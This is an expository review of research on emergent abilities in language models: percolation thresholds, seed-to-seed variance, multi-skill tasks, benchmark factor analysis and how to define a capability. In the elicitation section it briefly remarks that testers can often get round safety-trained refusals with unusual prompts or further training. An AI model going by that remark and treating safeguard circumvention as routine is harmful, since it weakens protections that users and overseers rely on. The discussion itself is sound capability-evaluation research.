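Nayak and Varshney infer that a plateau may mean further jumps are coming. But accuracy would also level off if the benchmark had no questions from higher levels, or if further scaling never reached the next threshold. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the levels of the remaining questions, and the paper's numbers are illustrative, not measured from a benchmark. Transitivity is also a strong assumption. The diffusion models that drew small triangles instead of small circles had seen small triangles, triangles in both colours, and circles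 in both colours. These examples formed a path from "small" to "circle", but the models could not combine the two.

### An artificial language with known structure

Lubana and colleagues tested a percolation threshold against trained transformers. They first proposed a narrower definition of emergence than the usual one. A capability is emergent if:

1. performance on a task that needs it improves nonlinearly with scale;
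2. several tasks improve in this way at the same time;
3. the model acquires a structure underlying the data that the capability depends on, and progress on the capability follows the learning of that structure.

They borrow this idea from physics. When water freezes, many of its properties change at once because its molecules form a crystal. In-context learning counts as emergent under their definition because many tasks improve when it appears and researchers have identified the mechanism. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition would count only if other tasks had jumped with it and someone had found what they had in common. The definition excludes many of the cases that Wei and colleagues listed, at least until someone studies them further.

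The artificial language has a grammar, which determines the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints, which determine which properties can go with which entities. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The main version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences use only 15 per cent of the valid pairs. To get the rest right, a model has to work out which entities and properties belong to the same class.

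Lubana and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to write sentences, to put scrambled sentences back in order, and to write sentences containing given words. Each training batch was new, so the models had little chance to memorise whole sentences. They learned in three phases:

- Within about 100 steps, the models began to write grammatical sentences, and the share of words they placed correctly when unscrambling began to rise.
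- At about 1,000 steps, they went from almost no correct combinations of subject, verb and object to nearly perfect ones. Unscrambling and writing with given words suddenly improved soon afterwards.
- At about 10,000 steps, they began to improve at matching entities with descriptions, and eventually got 30 to 35 per cent right.

With ten classes, guessing would get 10 per cent of descriptions right. The researchers estimate that a model relying on memorised pairs would get about 15 per cent right at the start of the third phase, and 20 per cent at best. The models did better than that, so they were probably inferring pairs they had never seen. Scores with partial credit also changed suddenly, which makes it unlikely that all-or-nothing scoring caused the jumps.

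### The square-root law

To explain the third phase, Lubana and colleagues treat each entity-property pair in the training sentences as a link. If "man" and "lawyer" share a property, and the data also contains "the man walks", a model can infer that a lawyer walks. An entity and a property connected by a path therefore belong to the same class, and percolation determines how many such paths exist.

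Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the probability that a given entity and property have a link. A path that arrives at a property can continue to about pE other entities, and each of those leads to about pK further properties. A round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by p²EK. The connected group keeps growing only if this is greater than 1, so the threshold is

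p = 1/√(EK)

With E entities and K properties, there are EK possible links, so the threshold is about √(EK) links. For 1,000 entities and 10,000 properties, that is about 3,160 of 10 million possible links. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the threshold to about 6,320.

If the number of links grows in proportion to training steps, the third phase should begin at a step proportional to √K. Lubana and colleagues trained models on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties. They checked the prediction by dividing the training steps by different powers of K and judging which power made the curves from different languages line up:

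| Performance measured | Power of K that fits | Implied delay from 14,800 to 38,800 properties |
|---|---|---|
| Valid subject, verb and object | 0 | none |
| Valid descriptions | 0.5 | 1.6 times as many steps |
| Unscrambling descriptions, 900 entities | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Unscrambling descriptions, 1,800 entities | about 2 | 6.9 times |

The predicted power of 0.5 fitted the validity of descriptions, even when the researchers doubled the number of entities or used only two classes. But they tested a narrow range of K and judged the fit partly by eye. For the related probability of a valid description, any power between 0.5 and 1 was plausible, though 0.5 aligned the transition points better.

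Unscrambling didn't follow the square-root law, although it depends on the same knowledge. Lubana and colleagues can't explain the higher exponents, but suspect that the models also have to learn a separate mechanism for reordering words. A benchmark is more like unscrambling than a direct check of the underlying structure. A forecaster who applied the square-root law to the unscrambling score would have expected a delay by a factor of 1.6, but the actual factor was 4.2.

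The law also doesn't predict the threshold's position correctly. The main version of the language needs about 4,000 links. About a quarter of the 128 sentences in each batch describe an entity, so a model sees about 32 descriptions per step and would have 4,000 different links after roughly 130 steps, but the third phase began at about 10,000 steps. A network may have to see a pair several times before it learns the link, which could explain the delay. But this would change the law, because repeats become rarer as the number of possible pairs grows. If a network needed to see each pair twice, the threshold would grow as roughly K^0.75.

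### Subtasks from percolation

In *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, Ari Brill derives the quantization model's power law from percolation. Brill treats every possible input as a point on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule gives the right output for both. The links depend only on the data, not on what a network has learned. Each connected cluster is a subtask, such as writing sonnets or choosing chess moves.

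At the percolation threshold, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^−τ. On grids with six or more dimensions, τ is 5/2. The derivation then has three steps:

1. A random input belongs to a cluster of size s with probability proportional to s × s^−τ, so the chance that its cluster has size s or more is proportional to s^−(τ−2), or s^−1/2.
2. If a cluster's rank k, counting from the largest, is proportional to this chance, then its size is proportional to k^−2.
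3. Learning a cluster's rule reduces the loss in proportion to the cluster's size. The quantization model writes this reduction as k^−(α+1), so α = 1.

The second step ranks clusters by the share of inputs in them. Counting the clusters of size s or more would make size proportional to k^−2/3, which is too flat because the quantization model needs a power steeper than −1.

With α = 1, and if networks learn each rule quickly, doubling a network's capacity should halve its loss above the floor. In language models, doubling the parameters reduces that loss by only about 6 per cent, based on the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured. Even the corrected Chinchilla exponent implies that the parameter term falls by only about 21 per cent. Brill measures capacity by a network's effective degrees of freedom, and leaves open how these relate to parameters. In the theory, loss also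 falls more slowly if each cluster's rule is hard to learn. The theory therefore offers a reason for power laws in general, but it doesn't yet predict the one found in language models.

If the links are denser than the threshold, most of the data belongs to one giant cluster, and a network improves by approximating a single complicated function more closely rather than by learning many separate subtasks. A network would therefore learn discrete skills in order of frequency only if the density of links in its data were at or below the threshold. Whether natural text is in that range has to be tested empirically, which would require a way to decide when two pieces of text follow the same rule.

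### Moving a threshold in ordinary text

The theories disagree about how much harder it is to combine more skills. In Okawa and colleagues' formula, going from one skill to sixteen multiplies the number of training steps by less than five. By Arora and Goyal's approximation, extending their guarantee from single skills to combinations of sixteen takes 10,000 times the parameters and 10,000 times the text. Training steps are not the same as scale, and the guarantee may be far too cautious, but a developer could not plan with a range that wide. To choose between the formulas, researchers would need a set of tasks that differ only in how many skills they require.

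As in the parity experiments, the researchers knew the structure of the data because they had designed it. For three-digit addition in ordinary text, the number of component skills depends on how one divides the task. Carrying could be one skill or several, and the accuracy implied by (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n or γ^m changes greatly with that choice. The square-root law requires a similar choice of entities and properties.

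Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for such structures in open models, starting with abilities that combine facts much as their artificial language does. An intermediate test would be to add known numbers of invented entities and properties to ordinary training text and check whether the threshold still scales as √K when the model is also learning from the rest of the text. If it did, the law could be used to predict one threshold from another observed one, the same kind of relative forecast that the quantization model allows.

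## Chance differences between training runs

If chance decides whether a training run learns a skill, a chart with one run per model size can show a sudden jump even though the probability of learning the skill changes gradually with size. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, found that on some tasks the results of runs with the same design are bimodal, with one cluster of runs that learned the skill, another of runs that did not, and few in between.

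### One run per size

Suppose that runs which learn a skill score 80 on a test, runs which don't learn it score 5, and the share that learn it rises over four model sizes:

| Model size | Share of runs that learn the skill | Mean score | Commonest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10 per cent | 12.5 | 5 |
| Second | 35 per cent | 31 | 5 |
| Third | 60 per cent | 50 | 80 |
| Largest | 90 per cent | 72.5 | 80 |

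The mean rises by about 20 points at each step, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 80 between the second size and the third. A researcher who trains one model at each size has only four scores and can't see either pattern directly. If the scores are independent, there is a 70 per cent chance that a chart of them shows a single clean jump. The jump is most likely to come between the second and third sizes, but it comes somewhere else in more than half of those charts. In another 26 per cent of cases, a model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

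Two laboratories could therefore train the same four models and report different thresholds without either making a mistake. Chance might also explain the results on a few of the 14 tasks where a smaller PaLM model beat GPT-3 and LaMDA, although those models differed in data and design as well.

### Hundreds of copies of a small network

Zhao and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from 250 random seeds for a counting task and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and must write out every number from the first to the second. They trained it on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested it on sequences of 60. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately.

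Scaling curves for the counting task, drawn in the usual way with one seed for all sizes, showed a sudden jump with one seed and nearly a straight line with another. The same seed gives networks of different sizes unrelated starting weights, so the points on each curve are effectively separate draws, and sharing a seed doesn't make them comparable.

On the addition task, the most common accuracy across runs rose abruptly at a certain size. The mean accuracy, the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose more smoothly. However, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the number of layers rose from two to three, and when the number of heads per layer rose from one to two. Zhao and colleagues call these points the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs succeeded only at sizes above the minimum. The counting task also had a minimum. One-layer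 networks of every width were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on sequences of 60.

The minimum capacity for a skill depends on the task and the design of the network, but on a chart with one run per model size, the jump in performance can come at any size above that minimum. Published thresholds may therefore overstate how large a model has to be. At a size where 10 per cent of runs succeed, a researcher needs 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Chance differences don't fully explain sudden thresholds, since successful runs still appear abruptly at the minimum capacity. Below it, every run fails, and the number of failures doesn't show how much more capacity the skill requires.

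The runs still formed two clusters when scored by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of an answer, although the failed runs on the counting task were more spread out.

Mean accuracy on the counting task also fell and then rose as the researchers widened the network. Among successful runs, those with an accuracy above 50 per cent, accuracy rose throughout. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded, so a falling mean can hide improvement among the models that learn the skill.

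### Why runs end up in two clusters

Another of their experiments, with 80 seeds, suggests one reason for the split. Small networks learned to turn English statements into questions by moving a verb such as "can" to the front. "The dog can chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Can the dog chase the cat that can swim?" Moving the first such verb and moving the main clause's verb both give this answer, and both rules fit every question in the training data. The rules give different results for "The dog that can't swim can run", where moving the first verb produces the ungrammatical "Can't the dog that swim can run?" On such sentences, a network that moves the main clause's verb scores nearly 100 per cent, and one that moves the first verb scores nearly zero.

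Both rules fit the training questions, so the loss on those questions is no lower for the right one. The same problem arises with the long sums and sequences, because a method that works only up to the training length does well on every training example. Large differences between seeds may therefore be most common on tests that go beyond the training data. It is hard to know which tests those are for a language model trained on much of the internet.

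### Language models with a rebuilt layer

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from two finished models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each model's last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set. They repeated this with 80 different reinitializations for each mixture.

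When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies' scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or above. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around 25 per cent or higher. The larger model consistently reached that level with the 10 per cent mixture. The smaller model's clusters were also visible in the continuous loss on the answers. For the 10 per cent mixture, the researchers applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. If there were only one peak, the probability of a departure this large would be below 0.001.

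These questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Copies that scored near zero were failing to give valid answers, and many in the upper cluster had learned little more than to reply in the required form. Du and colleagues found a different jump on MMLU, from the guessing level upwards. The two Qwen models are also not fully comparable, because the larger was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller for two.

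The 80 copies all began with the same weights in nearly every layer, so they are not equivalent to 80 independently pretrained models. The experiment measures how reliably a damaged model recovers an ability, which could vary more or less than learning it for the first time. Zhao and colleagues ask for tests with models pretrained from scratch.

### When an ability arrives during training

Such a test needs repeated pretraining runs, and the Pythia family has them at small sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The tasks included continuing a repeated string of digits, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. They counted a model as having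 a capability if its most probable next token was correct at the end of training, and they dated emergence to the first saved checkpoint at which it was correct.

At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to repeat the digits. Some of the smaller models never did. Successful runs learned this at widely varying times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. But for most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise could have been more gradual than it looks.

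Random timing alone could produce two clusters of runs, one with a skill and one without. If runs of the same design would learn the skill at steps spread evenly between 60,000 and 220,000, and training stops at step 143,000, about half will have learned it. Larger models learn earlier, so more of them do so before training stops. If runs fail for this reason, training them for longer should help, whereas a network that has settled on the wrong grammatical rule might keep that rule even with more training.

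Baherwani and colleagues traced the appearance of these abilities to attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. In the digit task, a previous-token head and a copying head formed, much like the pair that produces induction. To test whether such patterns caused the improvement, they recorded the patterns in the first checkpoint that had the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, leaving its other weights unchanged. Doing this for up to 16 heads gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability.

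The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the heads that most raised the probability of the right answer to the same prompt. But in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads chosen for different repetition prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent for random sets, so the choice wasn't arbitrary. The method can't forecast an ability, because it takes the attention patterns from a model that already has it.

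### What makes a pattern hard to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task for which it is known, which they call a sparse linear map. Each sequence begins with 16 random bits. Each of the next 16 bits records whether the sum of three particular bits from the first group is odd or even, as in sparse parity. A one-layer transformer's loss on this task stayed flat for long stretches and fell in steps as the network learned one output bit after another. During one step, two attention heads abruptly switched from attending to all the input bits about equally to attending to the three that mattered. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

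When the researchers biased every head towards the correct bits, the network learned the whole task almost at once. Finding those bits was the hard part, and the difficulty depended on how many bits mattered and how many the input contained. With 8 input bits, the network could learn any version of the task. With 16, learning was hardest when about half of them mattered. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16. With 32 input bits, the network learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

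A longer context had a similar effect even when the pattern was simple. In a second task, each cell in a row changed based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The flat stretch at the start of training grew as the rows got longer, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the attention heads towards the relevant cells cut the flat stretch to about 100 steps at every length.

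More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, though this fits poorly with the earlier parity experiments, in which extra width soon stopped saving time. More layers didn't always help. A one-layer network reliably solved the linear map, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it in the time allowed. A forecast based only on parameter count would therefore be wrong for this task.

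### Repeated runs and ordinary benchmarks

Ordinary benchmark scores mostly don't differ widely between seeds, so luck doesn't seem to matter this much for every ability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the project that produced the repeated Pythia runs, found that accuracy on standard multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across the ten seeds at each size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and in both the loss had spiked during training. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Average accuracy can therefore be stable even if different runs get different questions right.

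In the largest such experiment covered here, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the mean score was 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On MMLU, the mean was 26 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If half the runs had reached 40 per cent on MMLU and the rest had stayed at 25, the standard deviation would have been about 8 points.

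All ten models, however, still scored at chance on MMLU. When Madaan and colleagues had them choose between the answer texts instead of the letters A to D, they averaged 37 per cent, so they had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet use the usual format. A 13-billion-parameter model did learn the format. Its score jumped after about 800 billion tokens, and the jump also appeared in a continuous metric. Only this run covered the jump, and the other ten ended before it. Repeated runs through the jump would be needed to show whether seeds differ there. Even zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a success rate as high as 26 per cent.

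Du and colleagues' results are harder to explain if luck plays a large role. Models of different sizes had similar scores at the same loss, including on the benchmarks with a threshold. If each run had a substantial chance of missing the ability entirely, the scores should have varied more. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the order of the data was fixed. HellaSwag scores were again relatively stable. Chance seems to matter much more for some abilities than for others, and its role may also depend on the training recipe.

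### Forecasting the odds

For a task with two clusters, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. If p is that probability, s is the average score after success and f is the average score after failure, then

mean score = p × s + (1 − p) × f

In the example above, a forecast of 50 for the third size would match the mean, but no actual model would score near 50. A more useful forecast would be a 60 per cent chance of about 80 and a 40 per cent chance of about 5. A developer could estimate p at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones, provided the small sizes are above the minimum capacity.

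Estimating how often training runs succeed takes many runs. Four successes in ten runs are compatible with any true probability from about 12 to 74 per cent, and 40 in a hundred narrow the range only to about 30 to 50 per cent. Researchers seldom repeat even fairly small runs. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed training, used one seed per configuration and used its compute to tune the training settings instead. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its models and three seeds for its most important comparison, at 3 billion parameters. Across those three seeds, the method's measured effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so with a single seed the method could have seemed either to help or to hurt.

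Developers can't afford to repeat a full frontier run many times, and nobody knows how much the abilities of the largest models depend on the seed. They may vary less than those of smaller models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But agreement was weaker on infrequent tokens, and an ability that models have only just begun to acquire may depend on rare training material. One frontier run that shows such an ability is compatible with any success rate across seeds above 5 per cent, and one that lacks it with any rate below 95 per cent.

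## What counts as one capability

A forecast that a model will learn a skill in 60 per cent of training runs needs a clear definition of the skill. "Learning to add three-digit numbers" could mean getting one particular sum right, passing a test of sums, developing an internal mechanism for carrying, or reaching a level of general ability at which models can usually add. A network may reach these points at very different scales, so a forecaster has to choose one before predicting when the ability will appear.

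### Four candidate units

Researchers usually use a benchmark to define one capability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that researchers take to represent a task or a set of abilities. Sometimes the benchmark doesn't represent them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, so a programming test that misses a bug isn't sound. It calls a test complete if every output that meets the goal passes, so an arithmetic test that rejects "1,024" because of the comma isn't complete.

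A single test item defines a capability more precisely, but a model may answer one sum correctly from memory. Chance also affects results on single items more than it affects average scores. The repeated Pythia runs had similar average scores but agreed only moderately on individual questions.

An internal mechanism can explain why several abilities appear together, as induction heads do, and Lubana and colleagues' three-part definition of emergence requires such a shared structure. But different networks may do the same thing in different ways. If we defined addition as combining waves, which is how one network learned to add modulo 113, a network that carried digits would not count as able to add, even if it got every sum right. Some abilities may also have no identifiable location. Havlík argues that the ability to recognise cats belongs to a network as a whole, because it depends on weights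 throughout the network.

The fourth candidate is a statistical factor, a quantity researchers infer from how scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. It is the broadest of the four and the least tied to any particular thing a model can do.

### Averages and conjunctions

Suppose a network learns three skills abruptly, at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. It always answers correctly with a skill it has and never with one it lacks. One test has equal numbers of questions on each skill, and another task needs all three at once:

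| Training compute, in FLOP | Skills learned | Score on the mixed test | Score on the task that needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ | None | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 10²¹ | First | 33 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 10²² | First and second | 67 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 10²³ | All three | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

The score on the mixed test rises in steps, while the score on the combined task jumps once, when the network learns the last skill. The ability therefore appears at 10²¹ FLOP if we test one question on the first skill, at 10²² if we require 50 per cent on the mixed test, and at 10²³ if we use the combined task. These estimates differ by up to a factor of a hundred, even though everyone agrees about what the network has learned.

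Now suppose a hundred skills appear at evenly spaced points on a logarithmic axis from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Each adds one point to the average, so the score rises by about 33 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the steps are too small to see. The quantization model explains smooth scores on polygenic tasks in the same way.

Performance on tasks that need three of the hundred skills, chosen at random, lags behind the average. When the network has learned 50 skills, it can do about 12 per cent of these tasks, and when it has learned 80, about 51 per cent. It can't do a task that needs all hundred skills until 10²⁴ FLOP.

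Averages are also easier to forecast. If the network has an independent 50 per cent chance of acquiring each of the hundred skills by a planned scale, a forecaster can only guess whether it will have any particular one. But the expected average score is 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 5 points, so the forecaster can be nearly right about the average without knowing which skills the network will have. Errors on individual skills don't cancel out when one mistake affects them all, such as an overestimate of the quality of the training text.

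### Subject knowledge and answer format

A multiple-choice exam combines at least two skills, because a model has to know the subject and also convert its answer into a letter. Let k be the share of questions to which it knows the answer, and f the share on which it can use the lettered format. If the two are independent and the model otherwise guesses among four options, then

score = 0.25 + 0.75 × f × k

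The part of the score above chance is a product, so it stays small while either skill is weak. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained averaged 26 per cent on MMLU when answering with letters and 37 per cent when choosing between the answer texts. If choosing between texts needs no special format, the formula implies that the models had the knowledge to answer about 16 per cent of the questions but could use the letters only about a twelfth of the time. If their knowledge then rose to 50 per cent while their skill with the letters stayed the same, the exam score would reach only 28 per cent. Mastering the format as well would raise it to 62.5 per cent. To a researcher watching the score, this would look like a sudden gain in knowledge, although the models already had much of that knowledge.

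A continuous metric based on the probabilities of the answer letters doesn't separate knowing the answer from being able to use lettered options, because those probabilities depend on both. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU could therefore be partly a threshold for using lettered options.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) studies this problem with simpler skills than exam subjects. It borrows the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because of something other than the ability in question. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can say the names.

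For grammar, the researchers used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The direct method checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The prompted method asked the model which sentence was more correct and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the direct method generally gave better results. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, but it stayed fairly flat in two of the five model families, where the prompted results were close to chance at every size tested.

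Hu and Frank made similar comparisons for predicting the last word of a passage, completing patterns of digits and solving trick questions. The testing method mattered significantly more for smaller models, except on the trick questions. They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training in two of these areas, and in both the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding method. They conclude that the scale at which an ability appears depends partly on how well a model handles the test's other demands.

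However, the less demanding test isn't always more accurate. A typical trick question gives the total price of a chair and a coat and the difference between them, and the intuitive answer is wrong. When Hu and Frank compared only the correct and intuitive answers, small models gave slightly more probability to the correct one. But these models gave much more probability to other, atypical answers, so the forced choice credited them with solving a problem they would rarely have solved.

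### One factor behind many benchmarks

To look for a common factor, researchers arrange scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are called components. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, the first component accounts for most of the variation in scores.

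Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. The benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The first was a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

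Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so compute alone was a poor predictor across families. Ruan and colleagues instead predicted a new task's score from the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b))

Each task has its own weights w and constant b. The researchers fitted the formula to 47 models trained on up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested it on 30 others, using word unscrambling and questions in Persian, two tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They also tried three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of that level because many of the smaller models had already mastered the arithmetic. On all four tasks, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves,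 and the formula predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. It also worked for models released after the researchers had published their predictions.

This is good evidence that tasks with a reported jump can share a smooth underlying trend with ordinary benchmarks. But the formula predicts one test score from others, so using it before training also requires forecasting the components. The weights have to come from models that already do the task slightly better than chance.

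Later studies also found a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70 per cent, and up to three factors were distinguishable from noise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for five benchmarks, but from only 19 models. The programming benchmark among those five had almost no correlation (0.04) with MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test that the factor analysis left out.

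A first component that explains 80 per cent of the variance can still leave large errors on individual benchmarks. The remaining standard deviation is √0.2, or about 45 per cent, of the original. If scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, predictions from the first component will typically be off by about 9 points.

### What the factor measures

Model size may explain much of the common factor, but not all of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation explained by all the factors, and a curve based on parameter count explained about 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask,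 the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something besides size therefore links performance across subtasks, perhaps better training data or methods that help with many tasks.

Kearns then proposed a model that includes size explicitly and allows for the S-shaped relation between ability and score. In this model, two factors of similar importance, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent, replaced the dominant one. Kearns attributes this to separating size from ability, but the S-shaped relation seems to be responsible, because a version with that relation and no size term gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. The number of abilities researchers find with such an analysis can therefore depend on how they transform the scores.

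Whether one factor dominates also depends on which tests are included. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six domains, found a creativity factor that explained 81.5 per cent of the variation across 83 models. The figure was still 76.8 per cent after the researchers removed differences in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Creativity tests can thus have a dominant factor that isn't just reasoning ability. Tests of safety behaviour have a weaker common factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation across eight benchmarks, and three factors together explained 77 per cent. These benchmarks measure tendencies, such as how readily a model refuses a request, which need not all change in the same direction as models scale.

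Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, connects a common scale of ability with single questions:

probability of a right answer = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−s(θ − d))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, g is the chance of guessing correctly and s sets how steeply success rises with ability. Suppose a question has four options, so g is 0.25, and the model's ability rises from one unit below the question's difficulty to one unit above. The probability of success rises from 45 to 80 per cent if s is 1, but from 26 to 99 per cent if s is 4. Steady progress in ability can therefore produce a jump in success on a question with a high s.

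The Epoch Capabilities Index and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) place models on a common scale that spans many benchmarks. Forecasters still have to convert a forecast on such a scale into a prediction of success at a particular task. When Kearns used the logarithm of parameter count in place of θ, it explained 52 per cent of the variation on the most predictable subtask, spotting a humorous change to a name, but only 12 per cent on a set of puzzles about who is lying. *AI Cartography* (2026) models performance on each item as the result of a general part and a separate part specific to the item's benchmark. If abilities have this structure, even a perfect forecast of the general part would not help predict the benchmark-specific part.

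### Having an ability and showing it

All four units don't specify how hard a tester has to try before concluding that a model lacks an ability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Different elicitation can change the score without changing the model, so a definition of capability has to distinguish having an ability from showing it in a given test.

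Philosophers have long used a conditional analysis of human abilities, in which a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. Under this analysis, a language model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. Background conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. "Attempt" here describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't require the model to have intentions.

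The conditional analysis counts only attempts at the task, which excludes answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A tester can check whether the model is attempting addition by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and by writing "plus" instead of the symbol, which should not. The tester discards outputs that fail such checks and calculates the success rate on the rest.

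On this definition, one prompt that works reliably is enough to show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every prompt, including those nobody has tried. The smallest model known to have an ability therefore gives only an upper limit on the scale at which the ability appears, and a better prompt may lower that limit years later.

The conditional analysis gives an odd result for a model trained to refuse a task so thoroughly that no prompt could produce an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. One fix is to require that the model has a reasonable probability of producing some action that leads to success. Ordinary safety training is usually less thorough, since testers can often get round refusals with unusual prompts or a little further training. This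 suggests that such training mostly makes an ability harder to elicit.

An unlimited search for a good prompt may find one that supplies part of the solution. *From Grind to Grasp* defines capability as the targets a system can reach within given limits on work and input. If a change to the input reduces the work needed, the paper counts that change as assistance. Stating these limits makes a forecast more definite. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving it in a single attempt and a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. Whether it "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts it gets and on whether someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

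### Coarse, fine and practical units

One reason to use a coarse unit is that there is often no evidence that narrower ones are distinct. Kearns notes that if mathematics tests correlate no more closely with one another than with history tests, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Some subtasks in BIG-Bench Hard are almost interchangeable. For example, scores on a task about a table of penguins and one about coloured objects had a correlation of 0.93. But the correlation between a sports task and the puzzles about lying was only 0.11, so a single score would hide real differences.

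Fine units are more useful to engineers. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues propose detailed specifications of a model's behaviour as a common basis for designing, debugging and maintaining it. Fine units also let a forecaster measure parts of a task in small models that can't yet do the whole task. However, as with carrying in addition, there is no natural place to stop dividing, and each new unit needs its own data.

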